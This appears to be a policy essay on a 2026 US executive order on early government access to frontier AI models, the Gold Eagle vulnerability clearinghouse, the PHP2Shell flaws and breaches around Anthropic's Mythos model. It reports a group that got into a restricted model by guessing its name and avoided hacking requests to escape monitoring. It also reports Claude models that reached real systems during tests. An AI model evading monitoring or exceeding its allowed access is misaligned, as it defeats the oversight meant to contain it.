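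The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Gizmodo relayed reports of another explanation for the cancellation, that the heads of the leading AI companies couldn't attend and would have sent deputies.

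The industry's objections to the text itself mostly concerned time. Some companies wanted a period closer to 14 days, according to a news report carried by The Portland Medium. Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. He approved a revised text on the night of Monday 1 June, aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed it privately that day.

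The new limit was 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable change: the consultation with NIST would go through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks had delayed the order, but the president then signed practically the same document.

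Cooksey is right about the wording, but the cut from 90 days to 30 matters a good deal for infrastructure. While the government alone has a model, hospitals and software makers can't use it to look for flaws, and attackers may be catching up. If, as before, attackers have a comparable model 180 to 210 days after the developer is ready to share its own, each day of government-only access shortens the partners' lead, L, by a day. The table shows the head start that remains for partners that need 59 days to find a flaw, patch it and install the fix, and for slower ones that need 135.

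| Government-only period | Head start with fixes in 59 days | Head start with fixes in 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 to 151 days | 45 to 75 days |
| 14 days (some companies' preference) | 107 to 137 days | 31 to 61 days |
| 30 days (signed order) | 91 to 121 days | 15 to 45 days |
| 90 days (May draft) | 31 to 61 days | −45 to −15 days |

Under the May draft, the slower partners could have ended up behind the attackers. That is a worst case, since the government need not use the whole early-access period and might share the flaws it finds before the period ends. A later release would also slow attackers who learn partly by studying released models. Even so, the companies that wanted a shorter period could have argued for it on security grounds as well as on competition with China.

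Testers have limited capacity as well. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered models, the government would have had about six under review at any time with 90-day reviews, or about two with 30-day reviews.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that the draft also left unclear whether a developer could share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests while the US government had it. The signed order leaves this open. If Britain's AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it might have to wait up to 30 days before starting the kind of test it ran on Mythos Preview.

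### The dispute over a voluntary design

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). CSIS, a Washington think tank, came to a similar conclusion, arguing that the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. CSIS also doubted that the right officials were in charge, because the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and the White House chief of staff helps set up the process for covered models.

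A voluntary system also can't stop one developer from ending everyone's head start by releasing its model generally. If four companies hold back their models for testing and a fifth does not, the four lose up to a month of sales to it, which gives them a reason not to wait next time. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order creates the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it compulsory.

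Trump probably could not have done so by executive order. Just Security, though highly critical of the order, notes that a licensing requirement would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block one that had neither. The complaint is therefore better aimed at Congress. Even a strict American law would have a limited effect on the length of the head start, since it would not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Z.ai. But it would cover the fifth company if that company was American, which is the case critics worry about most.

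Other critics think the order gives officials too much power. The NSA applies a secret threshold, officials help pick the trusted partners by unstated criteria, and the partners can keep their privileged access indefinitely. Just Security argues that this suits both the White House, which gains a valuable favour to hand out, and the largest developers, which gain official backing for keeping advanced models within a small circle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the scheme's voluntary character a "fiction". TechTarget raises the same doubt about companies that want federal contracts, which may not feel free to turn down an important customer.

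Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, accept that it would let officials pick winners and losers, but argue that without an order the government would still get access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. Supporters can also point out that a developer may refuse to take part and release its model anyway, and that some secrecy is sensible because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a test they had seen. These replies address developers' concerns fairly well, but they are much weaker as answers to a regional power company left off the list of partners. The company has no model to withhold and no published criteria to meet, and it may never learn why it was passed over.

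Officials could also keep test questions secret while disclosing how they choose partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the NSA's assessments. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The extra check would take time, but publishing the criteria would cause almost no delay and would help infrastructure operators more.

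The main argument for cooperation is that it is faster than regulation. A federal regulation commonly takes a year or more to write, and by then attackers would have caught up with any model that prompted it. The order gave agencies 60 days, and NIST says it drafted the CAISI agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced a further agreement with the industry in September.

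But even if a rule took a year to write, Congress would have to pass it only once, and each test could still take 30 days, as it does now. Voluntary cooperation was also easy to interrupt. A few telephone calls in May held up the whole scheme for 12 days. The voluntary approach was probably the only way to have something in place by the summer of 2026, which is a good reason to have started with it but a weaker reason to keep it after Congress has had time to act.

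The September agreement, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, took the voluntary approach further. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers of control applies to the officials who receive the companies' models.

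## The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and help for small infrastructure operators

Early access improves security only once someone has found a flaw, fixed it and installed the fix. Section 2 of the order covers that work and help for operators too small to become trusted partners. The White House gave federal agencies six tasks in this section, five of them due by 2 July, 30 days after the signing.

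Two tasks were to strengthen the defences of military and other national security systems. A third required CISA to issue binding operational directives and other guidance. A binding operational directive requires civilian federal agencies to act, for example to fix a particular flaw by a particular date. CISA can't issue one to a hospital or a bank. For operators outside government, its task was to "facilitate access" to security tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples of such operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

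The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to collect reports of software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The White House budget office was to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools that detect flaws. The government's personnel office had 60 days to widen a hiring route for security specialists.

Section 2 adds no money. The grants it mentions would pay for finding more flaws, although by November maintainers had patched only one in eight of those Anthropic reported to them. A model is also less useful to a small operator than to a software company. A rural hospital could use one to search its infusion pumps for flaws, but would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix them.

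### What the clearinghouse had done by December 2026

The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, and that it used "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that it had no new budget.

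Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Officials did not name the companies and open-source groups that had joined, though SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August CISA described Gold Eagle as a tool for spotting duplicate reports and helping to check them.

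There seem to be no public figures on how many members Gold Eagle has, how many small operators it has reached or how many flaws it has handled. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much the programme would help. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who has long worked on how researchers report flaws, told the publication that the Treasury should record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

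Companies have reasons not to report flaws to Gold Eagle. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, relays a lawyer's warning that a bank which does so could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A large bank can ask its own lawyers about that risk, but a community bank may decide not to report. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, also expected participation to be a problem, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Companies can also take their findings elsewhere, since IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard all launched their own coordination projects in 2026.

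### From discovery to an installed patch

A security company using a model might need an hour to find that the water utility's login page doesn't check the length of a user name, where a person would need weeks. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate such searches so that organisations don't all scan the same program and leave others unchecked. Moussouris doubts that it can, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's work is more realistic.

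The company then has to check that the flaw is real by having the model try an exploit on a copy of the program. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because companies have become much better at sorting real flaws from nonsense. A flaw's severity is harder to judge, because it depends on how many plants use the program and whether they connect it to the internet.

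Five researchers may report the same flaw in different words. A model can compare and merge the reports in seconds, but only if they all arrive in the same place. Lorenc expects people to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination, and otherwise to report it directly to the software's maker.

Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws through VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. AI will rank the reports and pass them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts handle confidential disclosure to the makers. Moussouris says the centre doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months. Even if a model finds a flaw quickly, that wait might use up most of the head start defenders have to fix it.

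The patch for the login page is one line, and a model can write it in a minute. The maker's engineers still have to check that it doesn't break anything, such as by locking out a pump operator whose user name is already too long. Once the maker publishes the update, attackers can study it. They may be ahead even before then, since the security firm Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits.

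The experts in Cybersecurity Dive's article thought Gold Eagle would be most useful for publicizing patches. A utility that gets notices about a dozen products may not know which to deal with first. The government knows something about which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are attacking, and it could share that with the utility. CISA has also moved in this direction, ending its weekly round-ups of new flaws in September to concentrate on setting priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

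AI helps least with installing updates. One of the utility's few employees has to save the current settings, stop the pumps, install the update and make sure everything starts again.

### Why industrial control systems take longer

Engineers can safely test an update only on a spare controller identical to the one in the plant, which a small utility may not own. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment, points out that the White House's announcement left out how quickly patches should arrive and how anyone would test them on such equipment.

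Searching for flaws is also riskier in industrial equipment than in office systems. Some old controllers freeze when they receive unexpected data, and a scan may send them a lot of it. The safe way to use an AI model here is on a copy of the software or a test bench, which usually requires the manufacturer's cooperation.

Some custom-built systems will never get a patch. Cybersecurity Dive suggests the clearinghouse could help their operators reduce the risk in other ways. In the water utility's case, the engineer could cut the login page off from the internet and let only one computer inside the plant reach it. The flaw would remain, but an attacker would first have to get into the plant's network. Making this change might take an afternoon, while the patch may have to wait nine months for a shutdown. A small utility could benefit more from a page of instructions like these than from access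 to a frontier model, but someone who knows the equipment has to write them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be exposed even if its own code was sound, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026).

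| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit turns up one of the flaws, and work on a fix stalls |
| August 2026 | A review using AI raises the alarm about both |
| 17 October | Someone tries an exploit on a decoy server that Amazon runs |
| 20 October | Details leak, two days before the planned announcement |
| 21 October, 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees demonstration exploits and further attempts on its decoys |
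| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP's developers publish the patches |
| 25 October | The security firm Dream finds signs of a campaign that broke into 25 servers |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its list of those that attackers are using |

The longest delay had little to do with AI. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes an explanation from the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. Some possible repairs would have broken existing programs, some might have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes from many outside developers. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands. The small security team worked by consensus, feared making the wrong choice, and let the work stall and restart for months.

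The security firm Calif audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and soon asked for an urgent meeting with Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the foundation. The audits that led to the two reports used OpenAI and Google models. Calif already had a small exploit running, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). This made the danger much harder to dismiss, but about two months still passed before the patches came out. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation called the earlier delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that run on PHP to pay for security work.

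More people had to know about the flaws as the release approached, because distributors had to prepare fixed versions. They agreed to an embargo, under which nobody would publish anything before a set time. Chainguard shipped its fixes early. Lorenc said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision. A forum user also admitted to breaking the embargo but said they hadn't known about the restrictions, according to *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware).

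Amazon's evidence gives Lorenc some support. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company's finding that someone using an anonymous connection tried an exploit on 17 October against its honeypot, a server that exists only to attract attackers and record what they do. Amazon could not say how that person had learned of the flaw, or whether the exploit would have worked on a real server. But an early fix also shows other attackers where to look for the flaw, and most operators had no patch to install yet.

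On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, Greig reports. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and PHP's developers had issued fixes only for the four most recent versions.

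Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told WordPress.com customers that the company had protected all their sites and they didn't need to do anything. A rural clinic with its website there was probably safer that day than a larger hospital that ran its own server. For ordinary web software, a supplier that installs patches may be the best help a small operator can get. Such help is much harder to arrange for a pump controller that somebody has to stop before it can be patched.

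The attacks did less damage than many people had feared. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted about 209,000 attempts on its decoys by 28 October, of which only two succeeded, both from the same address. Not every decoy was vulnerable, so these figures don't give a success rate. Tsai also cites the computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the exploit has to hit the same slot on the server each time, which works on a quiet test machine, but that other visitors keep changing the order on a busy one.

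By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation, though attacks on decoys had succeeded. Dream then described what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that had used AI to help take full control of 25 servers, some in a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) instead reports 24 firewalls, and targets in four countries. Either figure is tiny compared with the number of servers that run PHP, but access to one server with the right information can be enough for espionage.

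### A store of unpatched flaws as a target

Whoever attacked Amazon's decoy on 17 October knew about a flaw that most website owners had not heard of. They may have found it independently, perhaps with an AI model, or learned of it from someone who had been told about it under embargo. Either way, a report of an unpatched flaw is easier to steal and use than a model's weights, because it fits in an email and using it doesn't require a data centre.

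Gold Eagle gathers such reports in one place, which Moussouris calls a "juicy target for adversaries". Suppose that 1,000 software makers each hold five reports of unpatched flaws and each have a 2 percent chance of a break-in every year. Thieves would steal an average of 100 reports a year, in about 20 separate thefts. A central store with copies of all 5,000 reports and the same 2 percent chance of a break-in would add another 100 stolen reports a year on average, but all 5,000 would be stolen together, about once every 50 years. The makers would still hold their own copies, so the store's risk would add to the existing risk.

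Anthropic's method of publishing only a hash of each report wouldn't solve this, because two descriptions of the same flaw in different words produce different hashes. Whoever looks for duplicates has to be able to read the reports.

The agencies involved have had security failures. Luta Security points out that keys to CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that bank regulators had to defend their security before Congress on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system. US agencies have also lost hacking tools. None of this shows that anyone has gained unauthorized access to Gold Eagle's reports, which go to Carnegie Mellon.

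Defenders of the scheme can reply that the CERT Coordination Center has handled confidential reports for decades, and that researchers trust it. If Lorenc is right that most reports will bypass the clearinghouse, a thief would also find far fewer than 5,000 reports there. But those that arrive will tend to be the ones that need national coordination, and they could be the most damaging.

The clearinghouse can limit how much a thief could steal by not holding vulnerability reports for long. If 100 reports arrive each week and analysts take a week to pass each one on, about 100 are waiting at any time, compared with about 800 if analysts take eight weeks. Deleting each report once operators have had time to install the patch would also reduce the number stored. The store's appeal to thieves therefore depends a good deal on how many analysts work there.

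Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, thinks the government should never have built Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress gave CISA the job of spreading warnings, and that the administration should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with operators. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the agency was left out of the task force, and that experts feared the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

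The administration argues that CISA is helping to run the clearinghouse and that AI can do much of the sorting. Putting the Treasury in charge also made some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview. But sorting is already quick, and Gold Eagle still needs people to contact software makers, judge which plants are at risk and explain to a utility what to do when it can't install a patch. More analysts at the CERT Coordination Center would help with contacting software makers and reduce the backlog of reports that a thief could steal. The other two jobs require people who know the operators and their equipment, and Stamos is probably right that the government could rebuild that knowledge fastest at CISA.

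## Unauthorised use of Mythos through a contractor, and how partners are chosen

Unauthorised access to a model can expose many more flaws than a stolen vulnerability report, which exposes only one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a small online group reportedly began using it the same day with the help of someone who worked for a contractor. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later. In October, a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Neither case involved a direct attack on the systems that hold Anthropic's models.

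### What happened in April

The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. They knew that one existed. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, where Fortune found them.

One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, says the group used this person's credentials. They used details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI systems, to locate the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group finally guessed the model's web address, based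 on the addresses of Anthropic's other models.

A program that uses a hosted model sends the server a key, which identifies the account, and the name of the model to use. The server should check that the key is valid and that the account may use that model. If it checks only the key, anyone with a valid key can use a restricted model by guessing its name. Shane Fry, chief technology officer at RunSafe Security, said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the group had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If he is right, the check on which models the account could use was missing or too loose.

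Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect beyond that vendor. It did not confirm the date, the method or the number of people involved. Unnamed sources told Techopedia that the activity seemed to involve an external development platform, not the systems Anthropic normally uses to serve its models to other companies' software.

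The rest comes from Bloomberg's source, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show how they got in or what else they had done. The source said the group had avoided hacking tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them, and could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The claim about other models, if true, would make the incident considerably worse, and Anthropic did not address it in its statement.

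Anthropic does not seem to have announced how its investigation ended. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group still had access, so the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks. There are no reports that the group took the weights, so Anthropic could still revoke the group's access.

David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" could get access to Mythos, China already had it. He offered no evidence, and nobody seems to have produced any since. The Discord group used no advanced techniques and showed a reporter what it had done. A foreign intelligence service would have had more skill and kept quiet, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

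### Cathedral's intrusion in October

Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral to sell AI security tools to the government and companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft of Cathedral's report on Anthropic, which The Washington Post reviewed. According to the draft, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages by exploiting flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses.

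Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic account records. It said they had not accessed customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It also said they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both companies could be right about how long the work took if Cathedral counted its 12 hours from when it turned to the outside software.

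According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's fuller summary of the Post's article, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials, disabled the outside software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

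Cathedral wrote that the intrusion showed a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from a frightening result, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly taken part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had an interest in playing the intrusion down. Alex Stamos, by then chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company has difficulty with outside applications connected to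 internal systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

A senior administration official said it was shocking that anyone could so quickly breach a company holding something close to nuclear weapons material. The comparison goes too far, because Cathedral did not reach the models. But salary records and staff conversations can help someone who wants to reach them, because they show who works on the most advanced models, who might need money, and what projects are called. The Discord group reportedly found Mythos Preview with the help of this kind of background information.

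### Controls on partners and suppliers

The table lists six controls that would help prevent such cases or limit the damage, along with the failure each one addresses and a case it would miss.

| Control | Failure it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials tied to one person and to named models | A group shares a contractor's login and guesses a model's name | The contractor types in friends' questions |
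| Quick removal of access | A login still works after its owner changes jobs or a thief copies it | Misuse before anyone notices |
| Limits on networks and devices | A thief uses a stolen login from another computer | An insider misuses an approved computer |
| Usage monitoring | Unauthorised use continues for weeks | Misuse that looks like ordinary work |
| Audits of suppliers | Unsafe business software or a badly configured test system | A failure at the supplier's own supplier |
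| A duty to report breaches | Outsiders use leaked details before the developer hears of the leak | A breach the supplier hasn't noticed |

Passwords are easy to share, so each login should also require a physical security key. The contractor's friends then couldn't use the account from home without the key. Each account should also work only with the models its owner needs. These measures would probably have stopped the April group as Bloomberg describes it, and they cost little compared with developing a frontier model.

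The simplest way to remove access is to make it expire. If an evaluator's access ends with a two-week project, nobody has to remember to close the account afterwards. But according to Bloomberg's source, the contractor's employee was still in the job, so an expiry date alone would not have kept the group out on the first day.

**Networks and devices.** A developer can accept requests only from a partner's own network and from computers the partner manages. To protect model weights, Anthropic said in May 2025 that it limits how much data can leave its systems, controls the software on staff devices, and requires two people to authorise certain actions. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights because the file is huge, but it does little to prevent unauthorised use of a hosted model, whose answers may be only a few pages of text.

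Developers already monitor for harmful requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. But monitoring for attacks may miss unauthorised users who avoid hacking, as the Discord group reportedly did. A much simpler check would be to compare the accounts that have used the restricted model with the list of people allowed to use it.

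Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological weapons, but the same thing could happen to a monitor for hacking. Developers can guard against this by sending test requests that should trigger an alarm.

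Partners have their own reasons to dislike monitoring. A bank that uses a model to search its software for flaws produces a list of its weak points, and won't want the developer to store it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that monitors automatically for misuse but retains no customer data. This leaves one less store of secrets to steal, but investigators may have less evidence if they learn of a breach from a journalist two weeks later.

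**Audits.** A supplier's mistake can also let a model reach systems outside a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and that a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four such tests, all built by the same partner.

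Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Reuters. When it resumed them at the end of August, it had new rules for outside testers and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security (ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* gives the figure). An auditor could have checked for the original fault in a minute by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment. Developers should make checks like this before they hand over a model with no safeguards.

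Audits work less well further down the supply chain. Tom's Hardware traced the Mercor breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to AI models. That earlier breach allegedly resulted from fake security credentials from Delve, one of LiteLLM's suppliers. Anthropic could have audited its contractor thoroughly without learning of Delve. It makes more sense to assume that some supplier will leak, and to design access so that leaked names and addresses are useless without a personal login.

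**Reporting.** Anthropic's statement in April referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg. A contract could require every supplier to tell the developer within a day of discovering a breach, including one that exposes only background details. A developer told promptly about the Mercor leak, for example, could change any model names that outsiders might now guess. Suppliers will be slow to report a breach if they expect to lose the contract, so hiding one must carry a much larger penalty than the breach itself.

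Executive Order 14409 sets no such conditions for trusted partners, so developers have to write them into their contracts with partners and suppliers.

### Who should become a trusted partner

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that without criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. Its proposal, written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, would have NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function.

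A hypothetical criterion might admit any company that maintains control software for at least 500 water systems. A firm with 20 employees could then qualify, while a large company with good contacts in Washington might not. A rejected firm could at least see which criterion it had failed to meet. The division of labour is also sensible, because NIST is used to writing public standards, while the NSA and CISA know more about which systems foreign hackers are attacking.

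Selecting partners by function has to include a minimum standard of security, because a company can be vital to the water supply and still protect its passwords poorly. Without that standard, the most important organisations will get access whether or not they can keep it secure. Published criteria also help impostors, since a foreign intelligence service could set up or buy a small software company that met them. Someone would therefore have to check each applicant's owners and customers.

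The security standard should also apply to organisations that aren't partners. The April group got in through a contractor that evaluated models and may never have had to qualify as a partner, so even excellent criteria for partners would not have blocked that route.

Anthropic chose its first partners itself, but since October it has taken applications from security professionals and matched each person's access to their work. This is close to what the Federation of American Scientists wants from the government. It also makes it easier to give ten engineers at a bank access without opening the model to the rest of the staff.

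Anthropic decides who qualifies, and some applicants are also its customers or competitors. Government criteria would give rejected applicants a basis for challenging the decision, but would probably take longer to change if a new kind of attack suddenly made a different group of companies important. As a workable compromise, NIST could publish the functions that qualify a company for access and the minimum security standard, while developers check individual users and add their own conditions.

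### More partners and more points of failure

Lindner said each addition to the group made the model more likely to reach someone who shouldn't have it. Each addition can also protect more hospitals, banks and water systems. A calculation with invented figures shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose each partner has a 2 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use the hosted model, and these breaches are independent. Suppose also that the programme admits the makers of the most widely used software first, so later partners add less protection. The first 50 partners protect half of the country's infrastructure, 200 protect 70 percent and 1,000 protect 85 percent. The last two columns give the expected days of unauthorised use per year, first if each breach lasts 14 days, about the minimum in the April case, and then if the developer ends each breach after two days. Days on which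 two breaches overlap count twice.

| Partners | Infrastructure protected | Expected breaches per year | Days of unauthorised use (14 per breach) | Days of unauthorised use (2 per breach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 200 | 70% | 4 | 56 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 20 | 280 | 40 |

If breaches last two weeks, growing from 50 partners to 200 protects another 20 percent of infrastructure but adds 42 days of unauthorised use, or about two days for each percentage point. Growing from 200 to 1,000 adds about 15 days per point. If the developer ends each breach within two days, the second expansion also adds only about two days per point. Faster detection would therefore let the programme admit many more small operators at the same risk per point of infrastructure protected.

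This works only with hosted access. If each partner held a copy of the weights and had the same 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 64 percent with 50 partners and 98 percent with 200. Detecting the theft quickly would not get the model back. A programme large enough to include rural hospitals and local utilities would have to keep the weights with the developer or its cloud provider.

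The assumption that breaches are independent is too optimistic, because many companies use the same business software and a flaw like those Cathedral exploited could expose dozens of partners within hours. Small partners may also be easier to break into than large ones, in which case the later expansions would add more risk than the table indicates.

The table also leaves out suppliers. If each of 50 partners gave three suppliers access, and each supplier had the same 2 percent risk, the programme would have 200 points of failure and four expected breaches a year. Removing the suppliers' access would cut that to one expected breach. Going from 200 partners back to 50 would achieve the same reduction, but removing suppliers would lose much less protection if the partners could do the work themselves.

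## The unpublished framework of August 2026 and the risks of government custody

When a government agency tests a model before release, the model could leak from there too, and a developer can't replace the NSA as it could replace a careless supplier. Executive Order 14409 promised protections for models in government hands but did not specify what they would be. The White House put the details in a voluntary framework, which it completed at the start of August 2026 and has refused to publish.

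### What officials and unnamed sources have disclosed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with invited companies at the White House. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies that weren't invited had to rely on the press for information about the framework.

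Nearly everything reported about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on unnamed people briefed on those meetings. They said the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define either condition. During the government's 30 days, a submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

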